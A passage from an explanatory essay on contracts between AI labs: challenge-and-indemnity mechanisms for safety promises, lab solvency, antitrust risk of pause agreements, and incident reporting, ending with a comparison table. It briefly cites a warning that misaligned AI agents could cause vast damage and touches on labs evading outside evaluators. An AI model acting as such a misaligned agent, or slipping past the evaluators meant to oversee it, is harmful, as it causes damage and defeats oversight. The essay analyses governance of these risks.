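When challenged, an innocent lab signs the indemnity and a guilty one pays 20, so Lab A challenges only lies. A guilty lab that expects a challenge admits the breach, because admitting it costs 15 instead of 20. If a court asks what the 20 is for, Lab A can answer that Lab B chose to pay it to avoid an indemnity that would have cost more. American courts often enforce contracts that give a party a real choice between two ways of performing. Lab A's 25 is the price of using the procedure, since making a challenge breaks no promise.

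This version has other advantages. A false challenge costs an innocent lab 5 instead of 32. A guilty lab would also still pay the cash rather than sign, even if it could recover the whole 25 by bargaining with the other lab before the outsider received it, because signing would cost it 25 after the refund. The weakness is that lying costs less, so a guilty lab confesses only if it thinks Lab A is more than 75% likely to challenge, although it has reason to do the work as long as that chance is above 40%.

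An arbitration clause would reduce the legal risk further, because courts seldom re-examine the merits of an arbitrator's award. But a court can still refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy.

### What a lab could pay

A promise to pay is only useful if the company can pay. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, and if a lab went bankrupt, people with claims under an indemnity would have to share whatever it had left with its other creditors. No developer could be sure of being able to pay for the damage Amodei warned of in his September essay. The Indian Express reports his warning that misaligned agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

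The payments must also grow with the cost of keeping the promise. The safeguard work in the invented example costs $8 million. Suppose instead that holding back a major model costs Lab B $1 billion. In the version without a fine, the payment for an admitted breach must then exceed $1 billion, and the cash option must exceed that payment. A guilty lab with a 10% risk of an incident would pay that much only to avoid an indemnity of more than $10 billion. For comparison, Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A lab might find an insurer to guarantee the indemnity for an $8 million promise, but finding one for a $1 billion promise would be much harder.

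Lab B's directors would also have to justify the risk to its shareholders. Holland & Knight lists directors' fiduciary duties to act in the company's interest among the legal problems with agreements to slow down AI development.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between competitors, prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements outright, including bare agreements to restrict output, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A safety argument is unlikely to make an agreement of the first kind lawful.

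An agreement to pause training could count as a restriction of output under antitrust law. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which a court would view very differently. The 1984 statute now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, but only partially. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers.

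A message game makes a pause agreement look more like a cartel. A cartel that wants to restrict output has to detect and penalize members who sell too much, and a clause under which Lab B owes Lab A money for launching early would serve the same purpose. If a court found the agreement illegal, it would not enforce the fines, and the signed contract would be evidence against both companies.

The safer course is to promise safeguards and leave launch dates to each company. Lab B could also make its promise to someone other than a competitor. It could sign the standing indemnity with an insurer and a public fund, and include the deposit of a model before a pause in an agreement with a government. Neither promise needs an accuser, so both work without Lab A. Embedded evaluators raise few difficulties of this kind because, as Holland & Knight notes, a company can invite them in without coordinating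 with anyone.

Reporting incidents falls between the other two cases. Competitors that tell each other about break-ins are not restricting output, but their reports could reveal unreleased models and commercial plans. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. A contract could send full reports to an authority and give competitors only what they need to protect their own systems.

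| | Outside evaluators | Holding back training or release | Reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a competitor see a breach? | It sees the published terms, but not evasion within them | It sees a release, but not training or safeguard work | Usually not before the public does |
| How well does anyone see it? | The evaluators see part of it | Weak signals from outside; even the developer can miss a running model | The developer may take weeks to connect the facts |
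| Is the breach still payoff-relevant? | While the developer has something to hide | While the unsafe model is in use or the extra training has value | While the incident could still come to light |
| Which test choice could separate the two states? | Cash, or a month of unrestricted access | After release: cash, or an indemnity. For training, discarding the extra work or paying more than it is worth removes the gain without revealing the breach | Cash, or a promise to pay if an unlisted incident emerges |
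| Who should collect? | An outsider drawn by lot | An outsider, never a competitor | The victim, with any settlement reported |
| Is there a contract between competitors? | No, only public pledges and contracts with evaluators | No | The Forum's agreement, under which sharing is voluntary |
| Main legal obstacle | Vague wording | Antitrust law, and the size of the guarantee | Defining an incident and when the developer discovered it |
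| Simplest workable clause | Make the evaluators' finding conclusive | A standing indemnity for releases; a deposited copy for pauses in training | A regular list of incidents, backed by a promise to pay |
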